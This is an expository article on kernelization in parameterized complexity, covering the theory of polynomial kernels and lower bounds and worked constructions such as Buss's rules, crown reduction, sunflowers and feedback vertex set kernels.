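# Kernelization: when a hard problem can be shrunk to a small core, and when it provably cannot

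## What does it mean to shrink a hard problem to a small core?

Kernelization is a technique in theoretical computer science for simplifying a hard problem before solving it. A kernelization algorithm quickly turns one input to the problem into another that has the same answer. Unlike ordinary simplification, it guarantees that the size of the new input depends only on one chosen number, the parameter, however large the original was. The parameter might be the size of the solution sought. The new input is called the kernel, or core, of the original. The technique belongs to parameterized complexity, a field that Rod Downey and Michael Fellows pioneered in the 1990s. Some researchers design fast methods that produce small kernels, and others prove that no such method exists for certain problems.

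*Kernelization* (2019), by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, introduces the idea with a chess puzzle in which White has to mate in two moves. A beginner might try every sequence of moves, but an experienced player sees that most of the pieces don't affect the outcome and shrinks the puzzle by thinking only about the rest. The player relies on intuition, whereas a kernelization algorithm comes with a proof that the parts it removes are irrelevant and an estimate of how much will remain in any given problem.

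### Problems and certificates

Complexity theory mostly studies problems with a yes-or-no answer. An instance is one input to such a problem. Two problems are the standard examples.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula holds. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold, each joining some variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (not y or z) all hold if y and z are true. If the clause (not z) is added, no assignment works, because z must be false, so y must be false, and then the first clause requires x to be true while the second requires it to be false.

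A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines joining some pairs of them (edges). The Vertex Cover problem is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether some k vertices together touch every edge. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a bar doorman who knows which pairs of guests will fight if both get in. The question is whether he can prevent every fight by turning away at most k people. With 1,000 guests and k = 10, there are about 2.63 × 10²³ groups of ten to consider.

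Both problems are hard to solve, as far as anyone knows, but their solutions are easy to check. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and a computer can check it by going through the clauses once. Such a proof is called a certificate, or witness. It is a short string that lets a fast algorithm confirm a yes answer. "Fast" means polynomial time, or a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length, and "short" means polynomial length. NP is the class of problems whose yes-instances all have such certificates. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Most complexity theorists expect that P and NP differ.

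The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which the no answers, rather than the yes answers, have short certificates. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer is no. Nobody has found a way to give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate that it is unsatisfiable. The obvious certificate lists every assignment with a clause it violates, but for n variables that list has 2ⁿ entries.

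A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem to another that maps yes-instances to yes-instances and no-instances to no-instances. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT and Vertex Cover are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either one would yield one for every problem in NP.

### Why no fast method shrinks every instance

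Preprocessing has to be fast, because a slow procedure could solve the problem and return the answer as a single bit. It also has to preserve the answer on every input without access to that answer, so the designer of a rule cannot assume that the answer is yes.

The core needs to preserve only the yes-or-no answer. Unlike a zip file, which lets its owner recover the original document, a core generally does not let anyone rebuild the original graph. *On the Compressibility of NP Instances and Cryptographic Applications*, by Harnik and Naor, studies compression in this sense. Preserving only the answer is still difficult because nobody knows a fast way to compute it, although one bit seems much less to preserve than a whole graph.

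Suppose a procedure could shorten any SAT formula of more than 100 bits by at least one bit without changing the answer. On a formula of N bits, it takes at most Nᶜ steps, for some constant c. Applying it repeatedly to its own output would shrink the formula to at most 100 bits in fewer than N rounds, and an algorithm can settle any formula that short in constant time. The whole process would take at most about N × Nᶜ steps, so SAT would be solvable in polynomial time and P would equal NP.

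Fomin and colleagues make the same argument for Vertex Cover, using a procedure that removes one vertex at a time. If each round shrank a formula by 5 percent instead of one bit, the same contradiction would arise sooner, since a million-bit formula would fall below 100 bits in about 180 rounds.

Programmers went on using preprocessing in almost every practical solver for hard problems, often with great success, while theorists had no workable definition of success. Molter and Zehavi (2025), in *On Kernelization with Access to NP-Oracles*, note that researchers regard the one-bit argument as the main reason rigorous analysis of preprocessing had to wait for parameterized complexity. But the argument rules out only a procedure that shrinks *every* instance. It still allows one that shrinks many instances enormously and returns the others unchanged, provided that a definition can state in advance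 which instances must shrink.

### Measuring size against a parameter

Each instance comes with a number k, called the parameter. Kernelization must shrink instances much larger than k, but may leave those already small compared with k as they are. Formally, a parameterized problem is a set of pairs (x, k), where x is the instance written as a string. For Vertex Cover, k is usually the number of vertices allowed in the cover. For SAT, one common choice is the number of variables, which can be far smaller than the formula. Each variable can appear in a clause plainly, appear negated, or be absent, so 20 variables allow about 3.5 billion different clauses.

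A problem can have many parameters, and choosing a good one is partly a matter of judgment. Cygan and colleagues say that there should be some reason to expect the parameter to be small in an application, and that the explosion in running time should depend on the parameter alone.

A kernelization algorithm takes (x, k) and returns, in time polynomial in the length of x and in k, a pair (x′, k′) of the same problem such that

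- (x′, k′) is a yes-instance exactly when (x, k) is, and
- the length of x′ plus k′ is at most g(k), for some computable function g.

If g is a polynomial, such as k² or 5k³, the problem has a polynomial kernel. The one-bit argument does not rule this out. The first run may shrink a gigabyte to g(k) bits, but a second run need not shrink it any further, so repetition does not lead to a solution.

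*Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) warns that the reduction must run in time polynomial in both the parameter and the input size. If the algorithm could spend time exponential in k, it could solve many of these problems and return a trivial core. The core's size is formally measured in bits, although researchers working on graphs often count vertices and edges separately. Vertex Cover, for example, has a kernel with at most 2k vertices, but for k = 50 those 100 vertices may have up to 4,950 edges among them.

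A compression is like a kernel, except that the short output may be an instance of any other problem, even one that no algorithm can decide. Every kernel is therefore a compression. Fomin and colleagues show that a compression of polynomial size also yields a polynomial kernel under mild conditions, namely that the original problem is NP-hard and the target problem is in NP. The short output can then be reduced to an instance of the original problem in time polynomial in the output's length, so the new instance still has size polynomial in k. Compressions matter mostly for negative results, because a proof that rules out every polynomial compression is stronger than one that rules out only polynomial kernels.

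### Which problems have a kernel at all

A parameterized problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm decides every instance of length N with parameter k in at most f(k) × Nᶜ steps, where f is a computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow very fast, but the definition excludes running times like Nᵏ, where the exponent of N depends on k.

Vertex Cover qualifies. Every edge needs at least one of its two endpoints in the cover, so the algorithm picks an edge that no chosen vertex touches, tries one endpoint, and if that fails tries the other. Each choice uses up one of the k permitted vertices, so there are at most about 2ᵏ combinations of choices. For the bar with 1,000 guests and k = 10, Cygan and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly ten million operations after the doorman has dealt with the guests who have too many enemies, which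 is a fraction of a second on a laptop. Graph coloring does not qualify unless P = NP. Deciding whether five colors suffice to color a graph, with different colors at the two ends of every edge, is already NP-complete, and an algorithm running in f(k) × Nᶜ steps, with k the number of colors, would decide it in polynomial time.

The link to kernels is exact: *a decidable parameterized problem has a kernel if and only if it is fixed-parameter tractable.* (Decidable means that some algorithm, however slow, always gives the right answer.)

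For one direction, suppose a problem has a kernelization algorithm. Running it on (x, k) takes polynomial time and produces a core of size at most g(k). Since the problem is decidable, some algorithm solves the core in time bounded by a function of k. The total time is a polynomial in N plus a function of k, which fits the definition of fixed-parameter tractability.

For the other direction, suppose an algorithm A decides the problem in at most f(k) × Nᶜ steps. Run A on the instance, but stop it after Nᶜ⁺¹ steps. If A has finished by then, the answer is in hand, and it is enough to return some fixed tiny instance with that answer. If A has not finished, then f(k) × Nᶜ must be greater than Nᶜ⁺¹, so N is less than f(k). In that case the instance is already small by the standard of the definition, and returning it unchanged gives a core of size at most f(k) + k. ∎

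The decidability condition is necessary. If the parameter of an undecidable problem is the length of the input, every instance is its own core, of size 2k, but no algorithm solves the problem.

### Why the size of the core is the real question

The algorithm in the second half of that proof never simplifies an instance. It either solves it outright or returns it unchanged. For SAT with the number of variables, k, as the parameter, trying all assignments takes about 2ᵏ times a polynomial in the formula's length, so every formula shorter than about 2ᵏ bits may count as a core. With 50 variables, that threshold is about 1.1 quadrillion bits, or 140 terabytes. A machine reading a billion bits a second would need thirteen days to read a core of that size.

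| k | k² | 2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

At k = 50, the exponential bound 2ᵏ is about 450 billion times the quadratic bound k². Doubling k multiplies k² by four but squares 2ᵏ. Because of this gap, once researchers know that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable, and therefore has a kernel, they ask whether it has a polynomial one. A polynomial bound is not always smaller at practical values of k. For example, k¹⁰ is larger than 2ᵏ at k = 50, and 2ᵏ overtakes it only at k = 59. But many of the kernels researchers have built for particular problems are quadratic or even linear in size.

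A problem with a small core can still be hard to solve. Fernau and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishable Parameterized Problems and Strict Polynomial Kernelization*, point out that an algorithm running in f(k) times a polynomial always gives a kernel of size f(k), but that the converse does not hold in general for the same f. Vertex Cover has a kernel of 2k vertices, yet an algorithm running in 2k times a polynomial would prove P = NP. As far as anyone knows, solving the kernel still takes time exponential in k.

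A good running time does not guarantee a small core either. In *On Problems Without Polynomial Kernels* (2009), Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues constructed problems that an algorithm can solve in about 2ᵏ × N steps but whose kernels must have size exponential in k. Their proof relies on no unproven assumption. Those problems are artificial, but a more natural example is k-Path, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a path of length k that visits no vertex twice. Like Vertex Cover, k-Path has an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in k. No one had found a polynomial kernel for it, however, and the paper gave strong evidence that none exists.

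### What the negative results assume

That evidence has to be conditional. If P equaled NP, a kernelization algorithm could solve k-Path in polynomial time and return a core of constant size. An unconditional proof that k-Path has no polynomial kernel would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. The known proofs instead assume coNP ⊄ NP/poly, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

"Poly" refers to polynomial-length advice. For each input length N, the algorithm is given a string whose length is polynomial in N. This string can depend on N but not on the particular input, so the same string has to work for all 2ᴺ inputs of N bits. It doesn't have to be computable. If a problem has only one meaningful input of each length, a single bit of advice per length therefore answers it, even if the problem is undecidable. For ordinary problems such as SAT, polynomial-length advice is too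 short to hold a table of all the answers.

NP/poly is the class of problems whose yes-instances have short certificates that a fast checker can confirm with the help of a short advice string that depends only on the input's length. The assumption coNP ⊄ NP/poly means that for some problems in coNP, including unsatisfiability, no choice of advice makes such certificates available for every yes-instance. Exchanging the roles of yes and no gives the equivalent statement NP ⊄ coNP/poly, which some authors prefer. The assumption implies that NP and coNP differ, and so that P and NP differ, but nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP. It involves advice because the impossibility proofs show that a helpful list of strings exists for each input length but don't give an efficient way to find it.

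The consequence usually cited if the assumption were false is that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Drucker (2013), in *Kernel-Size Lower Bounds*, explains this with games. Two players take turns filling in blocks of bits, and when all the blocks are full, a fixed circuit determines the winner from the bits. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. With one round, there is no opponent, so the first player only has to find a winning move, and the problem is exactly as hard as NP. With two rounds, the first player needs a move that wins against every reply. Each further round adds another alternation between "there is a move" and "for every reply", and the problems that reduce to games of d rounds make up level d of the hierarchy.

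Complexity theorists conjecture that every extra round adds difficulty. In 1983 Chee Yap proved that if NP were contained in coNP/poly, all levels from the third upward would coincide. A polynomial-time procedure could then rewrite any game of a hundred rounds as a game of three rounds with the same winner. This collapse would be less drastic than the one P = NP would cause, which would bring the whole hierarchy down to P, but no one has any idea how such a rewriting could work. When a paper states that a problem has no polynomial kernel unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, it means that building such a kernel would show that this rewriting is possible.

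## How is a small core built?

Most kernelization algorithms use reduction rules. A reduction rule is a small change to an instance, such as deleting a vertex, that takes polynomial time. A rule is safe if the changed instance always has the same answer as the original. The algorithm applies its rules until none fits, and its designer must then prove that the size of the remaining instance is at most some function of k.

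### Buss's rules for Vertex Cover

Samuel Buss found the standard example, a kernel for Vertex Cover, but never published it. A 1993 paper by Jonathan Buss and Judy Goldsmith gives him the credit. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there, and Buss's rules are as follows:

1. If a vertex has degree greater than k, put it in the cover, delete it along with its edges, and lower k by one.
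2. If a vertex has no edges, delete it.
3. If neither of these applies and more than k² edges remain, answer no.

To "answer no", the algorithm returns some fixed instance with no solution, such as a single edge with k = 0.

The high-degree rule is safe because a cover that leaves out a vertex must contain all its neighbors; otherwise, some edge at that vertex would be uncovered. If the vertex has more than k neighbors, every cover of at most k vertices must therefore contain it, leaving at most k − 1 vertices to cover the rest of the graph. (If k is already 0, the answer is no.) Deleting a vertex without edges is safe because it covers nothing. The edge limit is safe because, once the high-degree rule no longer applies, each vertex touches at most k edges, so k vertices can cover at most k² edges.

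The surviving graph has at most k² edges. Every vertex in it has an edge, so it has at most 2k² vertices. For the bar doorman who may turn away ten people, this leaves at most 100 quarrelling pairs among at most 200 guests, no matter how many people are queuing.

Suppose a graph has vertices numbered 1 to 12 and k = 4. Vertex 1 has edges to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Vertex 7 has edges to 6, 8, 9 and 10. Vertices 2, 11 and 12 form a triangle. Vertex 1 has degree 5, so it goes into the cover and k drops to 3. Vertex 7 has degree 4, which exceeds k now that k is 3, so it also goes into the cover and k drops to 2. The algorithm then deletes vertices 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which have no edges left. Only the triangle remains, with k = 2. Its vertices have degree 2 and it has three edges, one fewer than the limit, so no rule applies.

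Any two vertices of the triangle cover it, for example 2 and 11. Adding back the forced vertices 1 and 7 gives a four-vertex cover of the original graph. In general, if the rules forced p vertices into the cover, adding them to any (k − p)-vertex cover of the core gives a k-vertex cover of the original graph. The definition of a kernel requires only that the core have the same yes-or-no answer as the original, but rules of this kind also let the user recover a solution.

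If the same graph starts with k = 3, the rules take vertices 1, 7 and 2 in turn, which brings k down to 0. The edge between 11 and 12 is still there, so the algorithm answers no.

### A core with 2k vertices

Buss's rules apply to one vertex at a time. With k = 5, they delete nothing from the example, since no vertex has degree above 5 and the twelve edges are under the limit of 25. A method based on a theorem George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter proved in the 1970s uses the whole graph at once, so it still finds the triangle.

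Give each vertex v a number x(v), equal to 1 if v is in the cover and 0 if not. A set of vertices is a cover if x(u) + x(v) ≥ 1 for every edge uv, and the aim is to minimize the sum of the numbers. Finding the best zeros and ones is NP-hard, but if the numbers may take any value between 0 and 1, the task becomes a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The linear program's minimum is never larger than the size of the smallest cover, so if it exceeds k, no cover of at most k vertices exists. The minimum can be smaller than the smallest cover, as in a triangle, where giving each vertex ½ meets the condition on every edge with a sum of 1.5, but a cover needs two vertices.

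Some optimal solution uses only the values 0, ½ and 1, because we can turn any optimal solution into one that does. Among the vertices with other values, we raise those above ½ by a tiny amount and lower those below ½ by the same amount. No edge constraint breaks, because a vertex below ½ has only neighbors above ½, and those either rise by the same amount or already equal 1. The opposite shift is also allowed, because an edge from a vertex above ½ to one that doesn't rise has room to spare. The objective values of the two shifted solutions average to the original, which was the minimum, so both solutions are optimal. We can therefore shift until some value reaches 0, ½ or 1, and repeat until no other values remain.

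The algorithm can put every vertex with value 1 in the cover and delete every vertex with value 0. This is safe because some smallest cover contains all the 1-vertices and none of the 0-vertices. To see why, suppose S is a smallest cover. Adding all the 1-vertices to S and removing all the 0-vertices leaves a cover, because a 0-vertex has only 1-vertices as neighbors. If this new cover were larger than S, then S would leave out more 1-vertices than it contained 0-vertices. Slightly lowering the value of each missing 1-vertex and raising the value of each 0-vertex in S by the same amount would then reduce the sum of all values. Every edge would stay satisfied, because the neighbors of a missing 1-vertex all lie in S, so each of them either rises or already has a value of at least ½. This is impossible, because the sum was already minimal.

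Only the vertices with value ½ remain. If there are h of them and a vertices with value 1, the relaxed minimum is a + h/2. This is at most k, so h is at most 2(k − a). In the example, vertices 1 and 7 get the value 1, each corner of the triangle gets ½, and all other vertices get 0, whatever k is.

The crown rule reaches a similar bound without a linear program. A crown consists of a set C of vertices with no edges among them and a set H that contains all their neighbors. Each vertex of H must also be paired along an edge with a different vertex of C. Covering these separate pairs takes at least as many vertices as H contains. H covers them and every other edge that touches C or H, so it is safe to put H in the cover and delete C. In the example, H consists of vertices 1 and 7, and C consists of their neighbors other than vertex 2.

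Given a graph with more than 3k vertices, none of them isolated, an algorithm can either find a crown or show that no cover of size k exists. It first picks edges that share no endpoints until it can add no more. If it picks more than k edges, no cover of size k exists. Otherwise, the edges have at most 2k endpoints, and the remaining vertices, more than k of them, have no edges among themselves. The algorithm then considers only the edges between the endpoints and the remaining vertices, and finds a largest possible set of disjoint edges. Because this graph is two-sided, a classical theorem of Dénes Kőnig guarantees that it has a cover of the same size as this set. If that size is above k, the original graph has no cover of size k. Otherwise, the cover is too small to include all the remaining vertices, so it must contain some of the endpoints. Those endpoints form H, and the remaining vertices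 outside the cover form C. This gives a core of at most 3k vertices, and a more careful version reduces it to 2k.

In 2011, Michael Lampis lowered the bound to 2k − c log k, for any constant c. But if a core had only 1.9k vertices and its covers extended to the original graph as they do here, putting the entire core in the cover would yield a cover at most 1.9 times the minimum. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that finding such a cover is NP-hard, a result listed in *OpenAI Math* (2026).

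### Sunflowers

Vertex Cover is a special case of d-Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether some k elements include at least one from every set in a given collection, where each set has at most d elements. In Vertex Cover, d = 2 and the sets are the edges of a graph. An example with d = 3 is a mechanic who has a list of malfunctions, each of which could be caused by any of three parts, and wants to know whether two broken parts could explain them all.

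Suppose three of the malfunctions implicate {pump, valve, fuse}, {pump, valve, hose} and {pump, valve, belt}. If neither the pump nor the valve is broken, the fuse, the hose and the belt must all be broken, which is more than two parts. The mechanic can therefore replace the three sets with {pump, valve}. The three sets form a sunflower, a family in which every two sets share exactly the same elements. The shared elements, here the pump and the valve, are the center, and the remaining elements of each set form a petal. If k + 1 sets form a sunflower, the sunflower rule replaces them with their center, or answers no if the center is empty.

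Buss's high-degree rule is the case d = 2. The edges at a vertex form a sunflower with that vertex as the center, and k + 1 edges that share no endpoints form a sunflower with an empty center.

Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved that any family of more than d! × kᵈ different sets with d elements each contains a sunflower of k + 1 sets. An algorithm can find one by choosing disjoint sets until no more can be added. If it chooses k + 1 sets, they form a sunflower with an empty center. Otherwise, the chosen sets have at most dk elements in total, and every set in the family contains at least one of those elements. Some element therefore belongs to more than (d − 1)! × kᵈ⁻¹ sets. The algorithm puts that element in the center, removes it from those sets, and repeats the search on them with d − 1 in place of d. Once no sunflower is left, there are at most d! × kᵈ sets of size d, and the limit is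 lower for each smaller size. For fixed d, the total is O(kᵈ), meaning at most a constant times kᵈ. For the mechanic, with d = 3 and k = 2, the limit on sets of three parts is 48.

### Feedback Vertex Set

The rules so far handle obstacles of bounded size. In Feedback Vertex Set, the task is to delete k vertices from a graph so that no cycle remains, and the cycles may be as long as the graph itself. The first polynomial kernel, from 2006, had O(k¹¹) vertices. *A Polynomial Kernel for Planar Directed Feedback Vertex Set* (Sheng and Xiao, 2026) reports that Hans Bodlaender and Thomas van Dijk reduced this to O(k³), Stéphan Thomassé to 4k², and Yoichi Iwata to 2k² + k. For planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, the best bound is 13k.

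Thomassé's O(k²) kernel starts with simple rules. A vertex of degree 0 or 1 lies on no cycle, so the algorithm deletes it. Any cycle through a vertex of degree 2 also passes through both its neighbors, so the algorithm removes the vertex and joins the neighbors directly. Joining them can create two parallel edges, which count as a cycle, or a loop, whose vertex must be deleted. Afterwards every remaining vertex has degree at least 3.

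Suppose that such a graph has n vertices, that no degree exceeds t, and that deleting k of the vertices leaves a forest, a graph without cycles. The n − k forest vertices each have degree at least 3, so their degrees sum to at least 3(n − k). A forest has fewer edges than vertices, so the edges inside it contribute less than 2(n − k) to that sum. More than n − k edges must then connect the forest to the deleted vertices, which have at most tk edges altogether, so n is less than (t + 1)k. Reducing every degree to O(k) is therefore enough to give a kernel of quadratic size.

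For this, the algorithm uses a theorem of Tibor Gallai to find, for a given vertex v, either k + 1 cycles that meet only at v, or a set B of at most 2k other vertices that breaks every cycle through v. If it finds the cycles, v must be in the solution, for the same reason as the center of a sunflower. If it finds B, removing v and B splits the graph into components, and v has at most one edge to each of them. If more than k components contain a cycle, the answer is no. Otherwise, if v has a very high degree, most of its edges lead to separate trees, and the degree rules ensure that each of these trees also has edges to B.

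A matching argument then picks a set H of vertices from B and assigns each of them two trees of its own, chosen so that the trees have no neighbours outside H and v. Each vertex of H lies on a cycle with v through its two trees. These cycles share only v, so a solution without v must delete a different vertex from each. It can do this by deleting H, which is at least as good as any other choice because the trees are then attached only to v and lie on no cycle. So some optimal solution contains either v or all of H. The algorithm records this choice by putting a double edge between v and each vertex of H, and it removes the edges from v to the trees. Repeating the step leaves every vertex with O(k) edges.

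These tools carry over to other problems. *Quadratic Kernel for Cliques or Trees Vertex Deletion* (Kumabe, 2025) applies them to deleting k vertices so that each remaining component is either a tree or a clique, a graph in which all vertices are neighbors. If a vertex ends up in a clique, then all but k of its original neighbors are joined to each other. If it ends up in a tree, then all but k have no edges between them. A vertex with 2k + 2 or more neighbors cannot meet both conditions, because the two groups would share at least two vertices, which would have to be both joined and not joined. The algorithm can therefore determine whether each such vertex would end up in a clique or a tree if it is not deleted. Kumabe then used Thomassé's rules almost unchanged on the tree side and reduced the core from O(k⁴) vertices to O(k²).

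### Replacing large parts with a small boundary

Designing rules by hand for each problem takes a lot of work. A more general method replaces whole regions of a graph. Suppose a large region connects to the rest of the graph only through a few boundary vertices. The region then affects the rest only through its optimal solution value for each possible set of choices at the boundary. Two regions with the same table of values, up to a fixed difference, are interchangeable.

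In this Vertex Cover example, a path of 1,001 vertices joins two boundary vertices and has no other connections. The table compares the number of path vertices a cover needs with the number it needs when a single vertex replaces the path.

| Boundary vertices in the cover | Path of 1,001 vertices | Single vertex |
|---|---|---|
| both | 500 | 0 |
| one | 501 | 1 |
| neither | 501 | 1 |

The difference is 500 in every row, so the algorithm can replace the path with one vertex and lower k by 500. For a path of 1,000 vertices, the right substitute has two vertices, and the difference is 499.

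With a fixed number of boundary vertices, many problems have only finitely many essentially different tables, so an algorithm can store one smallest region for each table and swap it in wherever a larger region with the same table appears. The larger region must also have a simple, tree-like structure so that the algorithm can compute its table quickly. *(Meta) Kernelization* (2009) turned this into a theorem about whole classes of problems on graphs that can be drawn on a fixed surface, such as the plane or a doughnut. If the problem can be expressed in a certain logical language, and a small solution always lies near every part of the graph in a suitable sense, then the graph splits into few replaceable regions and the problem has a polynomial or even linear kernel. The constant factor is large, and according to the paper, kernels designed for particular problems should be much smaller.

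Region replacement also works on general graphs for some problems about forbidden minors. A minor of a graph is any graph obtained from it by deleting vertices, deleting edges, and contracting edges, which means merging their two ends. The minor-hitting problem, for a fixed finite family F of graphs, asks whether deleting k vertices can leave a graph with no member of F as a minor. It is Vertex Cover when F's only member is a single edge, and Feedback Vertex Set when the only member is a triangle. The problem has a polynomial kernel whenever F includes a planar graph, because the graph left after the deletion is then tree-like. It is not known whether one exists when every graph in F is non-planar. The most prominent such case is deleting k vertices to make a graph planar, for which researchers conjecture that a polynomial kernel exists.

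*Kernelization dichotomies for hitting minors under structural parameterizations* (Bougeret, Brandwein and Sau, December 2025) settled, for many of these problems, whether a small core exists when the parameter is smaller than the solution. In a graph made of a thousand separate triangles plus ten more vertices joined to them by arbitrary edges, breaking all the cycles takes at least a thousand deletions, so a core whose size depends on that number is of little use. But removing the ten extra vertices leaves only the separate triangles, which form a very simple graph, so one would like a core of size polynomial in ten.

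The right measure of "simple" is elimination distance, the smallest number of rounds needed to leave no member of F as a minor, when each round deletes one vertex from every connected component. The thousand triangles need one round. Bougeret and colleagues took as the parameter the number of vertices that must be deleted to reach a given class of graphs closed under taking minors. They proved that, assuming NP ⊄ coNP/poly, a polynomial kernel exists exactly when the class has bounded elimination distance. Their theorem covers every finite F that includes a planar graph and whose members all have at least three vertices and stay connected when any one vertex is removed. Earlier work had established such a dividing line only for Vertex Cover, where the criterion is different, and for Feedback Vertex Set.

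The kernel repeats two steps. It first deletes redundant components until their number is polynomial in the size of the known deletion set (ten in the example). It then moves one vertex of each surviving component into that set, which lowers the elimination distance by one. After a fixed number of rounds, the set is a solution of polynomial size, and the older kernel can then be applied.

Whether Vertex Cover has a polynomial kernel depends on blocking sets, which are sets of vertices that no smallest solution contains in full. If the minimal blocking sets in a minor-closed class have bounded size, a polynomial kernel exists. *Exploring Minimal Blocking Sets for Kernelization Lower Bounds for F-Minor Deletion* (2026) shows that this condition is not enough for Feedback Vertex Set, giving a class whose minimal blocking sets have bounded size but for which no polynomial kernel exists under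 the standard assumption.

### Storing connectivity in a matrix

Local rules and region replacement both failed on some problems, including Odd Cycle Transversal. In this problem, the task is to delete k vertices so that the remaining graph has no cycle of odd length, or equivalently can be colored with two colors. Whether a vertex matters can depend on paths through the whole graph, so inspecting its surroundings does not reveal whether it can safely be discarded. In 2012, *Compression via Matroids*, by Stefan Kratsch and Magnus Wahlström, gave a polynomial kernel for the problem using a new method.

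A matroid is a collection of sets, called independent, that obey the same basic laws as linearly independent sets of vectors. Kratsch and Wahlström used one that describes connections in a graph. In it, some vertices are chosen as terminals, and a set of vertices is independent if paths that share no vertex lead from the terminals to all its members. Each vertex can be represented by a vector with one coordinate per terminal, so that a set of vertices is independent exactly when its vectors are linearly independent. In a graph with a million vertices and 20 terminals, each vertex gets 20 numbers.

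For Odd Cycle Transversal, the algorithm first computes a solution whose size may exceed k but is polynomial in k, and derives the terminals from it. Whether a solution of size k exists then depends only on how many disjoint paths run between various groups of terminals. The terminals' vectors encode these numbers and form a matrix of size polynomial in k. Because the output is a matrix rather than a graph, this is a compression, which a standard reduction turns into a kernel.

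Kratsch and Wahlström soon added a second tool, representative sets, which identifies vertices that can be removed from the graph itself. The simplest case comes from linear algebra. Any collection of vectors with r coordinates can be reduced to a basis, which has at most r vectors. If a discarded vector is independent of a set Y, then at least one of the kept vectors is too, because if all of them were combinations of vectors in Y, the discarded one would be as well. So the basis can replace the full collection for every Y. The general theorem extends this to collections of sets of p vectors. If Y can be any set of q vectors, where p + q = r, it is enough to keep as many sets as there are ways to choose p things out of p + q.

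With this theorem, an algorithm can find a set of vertices that contains a smallest cut between every two groups of terminals, so the cut that will matter need not be known in advance. The set's size is at most cubic in the number of terminals. The algorithm can then remove any vertex outside the set and join its neighbors to each other, which preserves the size of every smallest cut.

These kernels are randomized because the known way to find the vectors is to pick numbers at random. With a small probability, the vectors represent some connection incorrectly and the core has the wrong answer. The method also gave randomized kernels for Vertex Cover with a parameter that is based on the problem's linear program and can be far smaller than the cover.

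Vertex Multiway Cut, a related problem, asks whether deleting k vertices can disconnect every pair of terminals. *Quasi-polynomial-sized vertex multicut-mimicking networks and kernelization for Vertex Multiway Cut* (Wahlström, November 2026) gave a deterministic kernel of size k^(O(log k)), answering a question Wahlström had posed in 2022. This size grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ᵏ. The construction builds a smaller graph that, for every way of dividing the terminals into groups, preserves the size of the smallest multiway cut up to a chosen limit.

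### Directed Feedback Vertex Set

In a directed graph each edge, or arc, has a direction, and a cycle has to follow the arrows. Directed Feedback Vertex Set asks whether deleting k vertices can remove all such cycles. Jianer Chen and colleagues showed in 2008 that it is fixed-parameter tractable, so it has a kernel, but nobody knows whether it has a polynomial one. Sheng and Xiao note that this is the first open problem listed both in Fomin and colleagues' textbook and in Bart Jansen's 2026 survey *Quo Vadis, Kernelization?*

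The counting step in the argument for undirected graphs fails for directed graphs. A forest has fewer edges than vertices, so many edges had to run to the deleted vertices. But a directed graph without directed cycles can be dense. For example, numbering n vertices and drawing an arc from every lower number to every higher one gives n(n − 1)/2 arcs and no directed cycle.

In September 2026 Sheng and Xiao gave a polynomial kernel for planar directed graphs. They start from an easy case. A vertex is ordinary if all its incoming arcs are next to each other around it in the drawing, and so are all its outgoing arcs. If every vertex is ordinary, one can split each into an entrance and an exit joined by a new arc without creating crossings. Deleting a vertex then amounts to deleting its new arc, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find the fewest arcs whose deletion breaks all cycles in a planar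 directed graph. The difficulty comes from special vertices, where incoming and outgoing arcs alternate more often.

The first step limits the number of special vertices. Some regions of the drawing are bounded by a cycle that follows the direction of the arrows, and every solution has to delete a vertex on each such cycle. As in Buss's argument, a vertex on too many of these boundaries must be in the solution, and if too many of these regions remain, the answer is no. This leaves at most about k³ of them. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and regions in a drawing, then limits the number of special vertices to O(k³) too.

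There may still be any number of ordinary vertices, so the algorithm moves to the dual graph, which has one vertex for each region of the drawing and an arc across each original arc. Deleting an original vertex corresponds to adding a group of reversed arcs to the dual, and the goal is now to make every vertex in each component of the dual reachable from every other. The algorithm marks O(k³) important vertices of the dual. For each other vertex, it records how many added arcs a path from each marked vertex would need, counting anything above k as k + 1. It then merges unmarked vertices with identical records. A theorem about planar directed graphs limits the number of different records, so only O(k¹⁶) vertices remain. The hardest part of the proof is showing that merging never makes an unsolvable instance solvable, since it can create new paths.

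Finally, the algorithm translates the merged instance back into the original problem. It writes the instance as a logical formula of size O(k³³ log k), makes the formula planar, which squares its size, and builds a directed graph from the result. This graph is the core, and it has O(k⁶⁶ log² k) vertices and arcs. Since k⁶⁶ alone is larger than 2ᵏ for every k from 2 to 610, the result is of theoretical rather than practical value.

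It also doesn't solve the problem any faster. Lokshtanov, Saurabh and Xue (2026) point out in *Single-Exponential Algorithms for Directed Feedback Vertex Set on Planar Digraphs* that the permitted number of deletions can rise from k to O(k⁶⁶ log² k), so trying all small sets of vertices in the core would be far too slow. They gave a separate randomized algorithm that takes about 4.24ᵏ times a polynomial. It also uses the fact that ordinary vertices are easy to handle. The algorithm guesses the special vertices in the solution at random, favoring those where the arcs alternate most, and then finds the ordinary ones in polynomial time.

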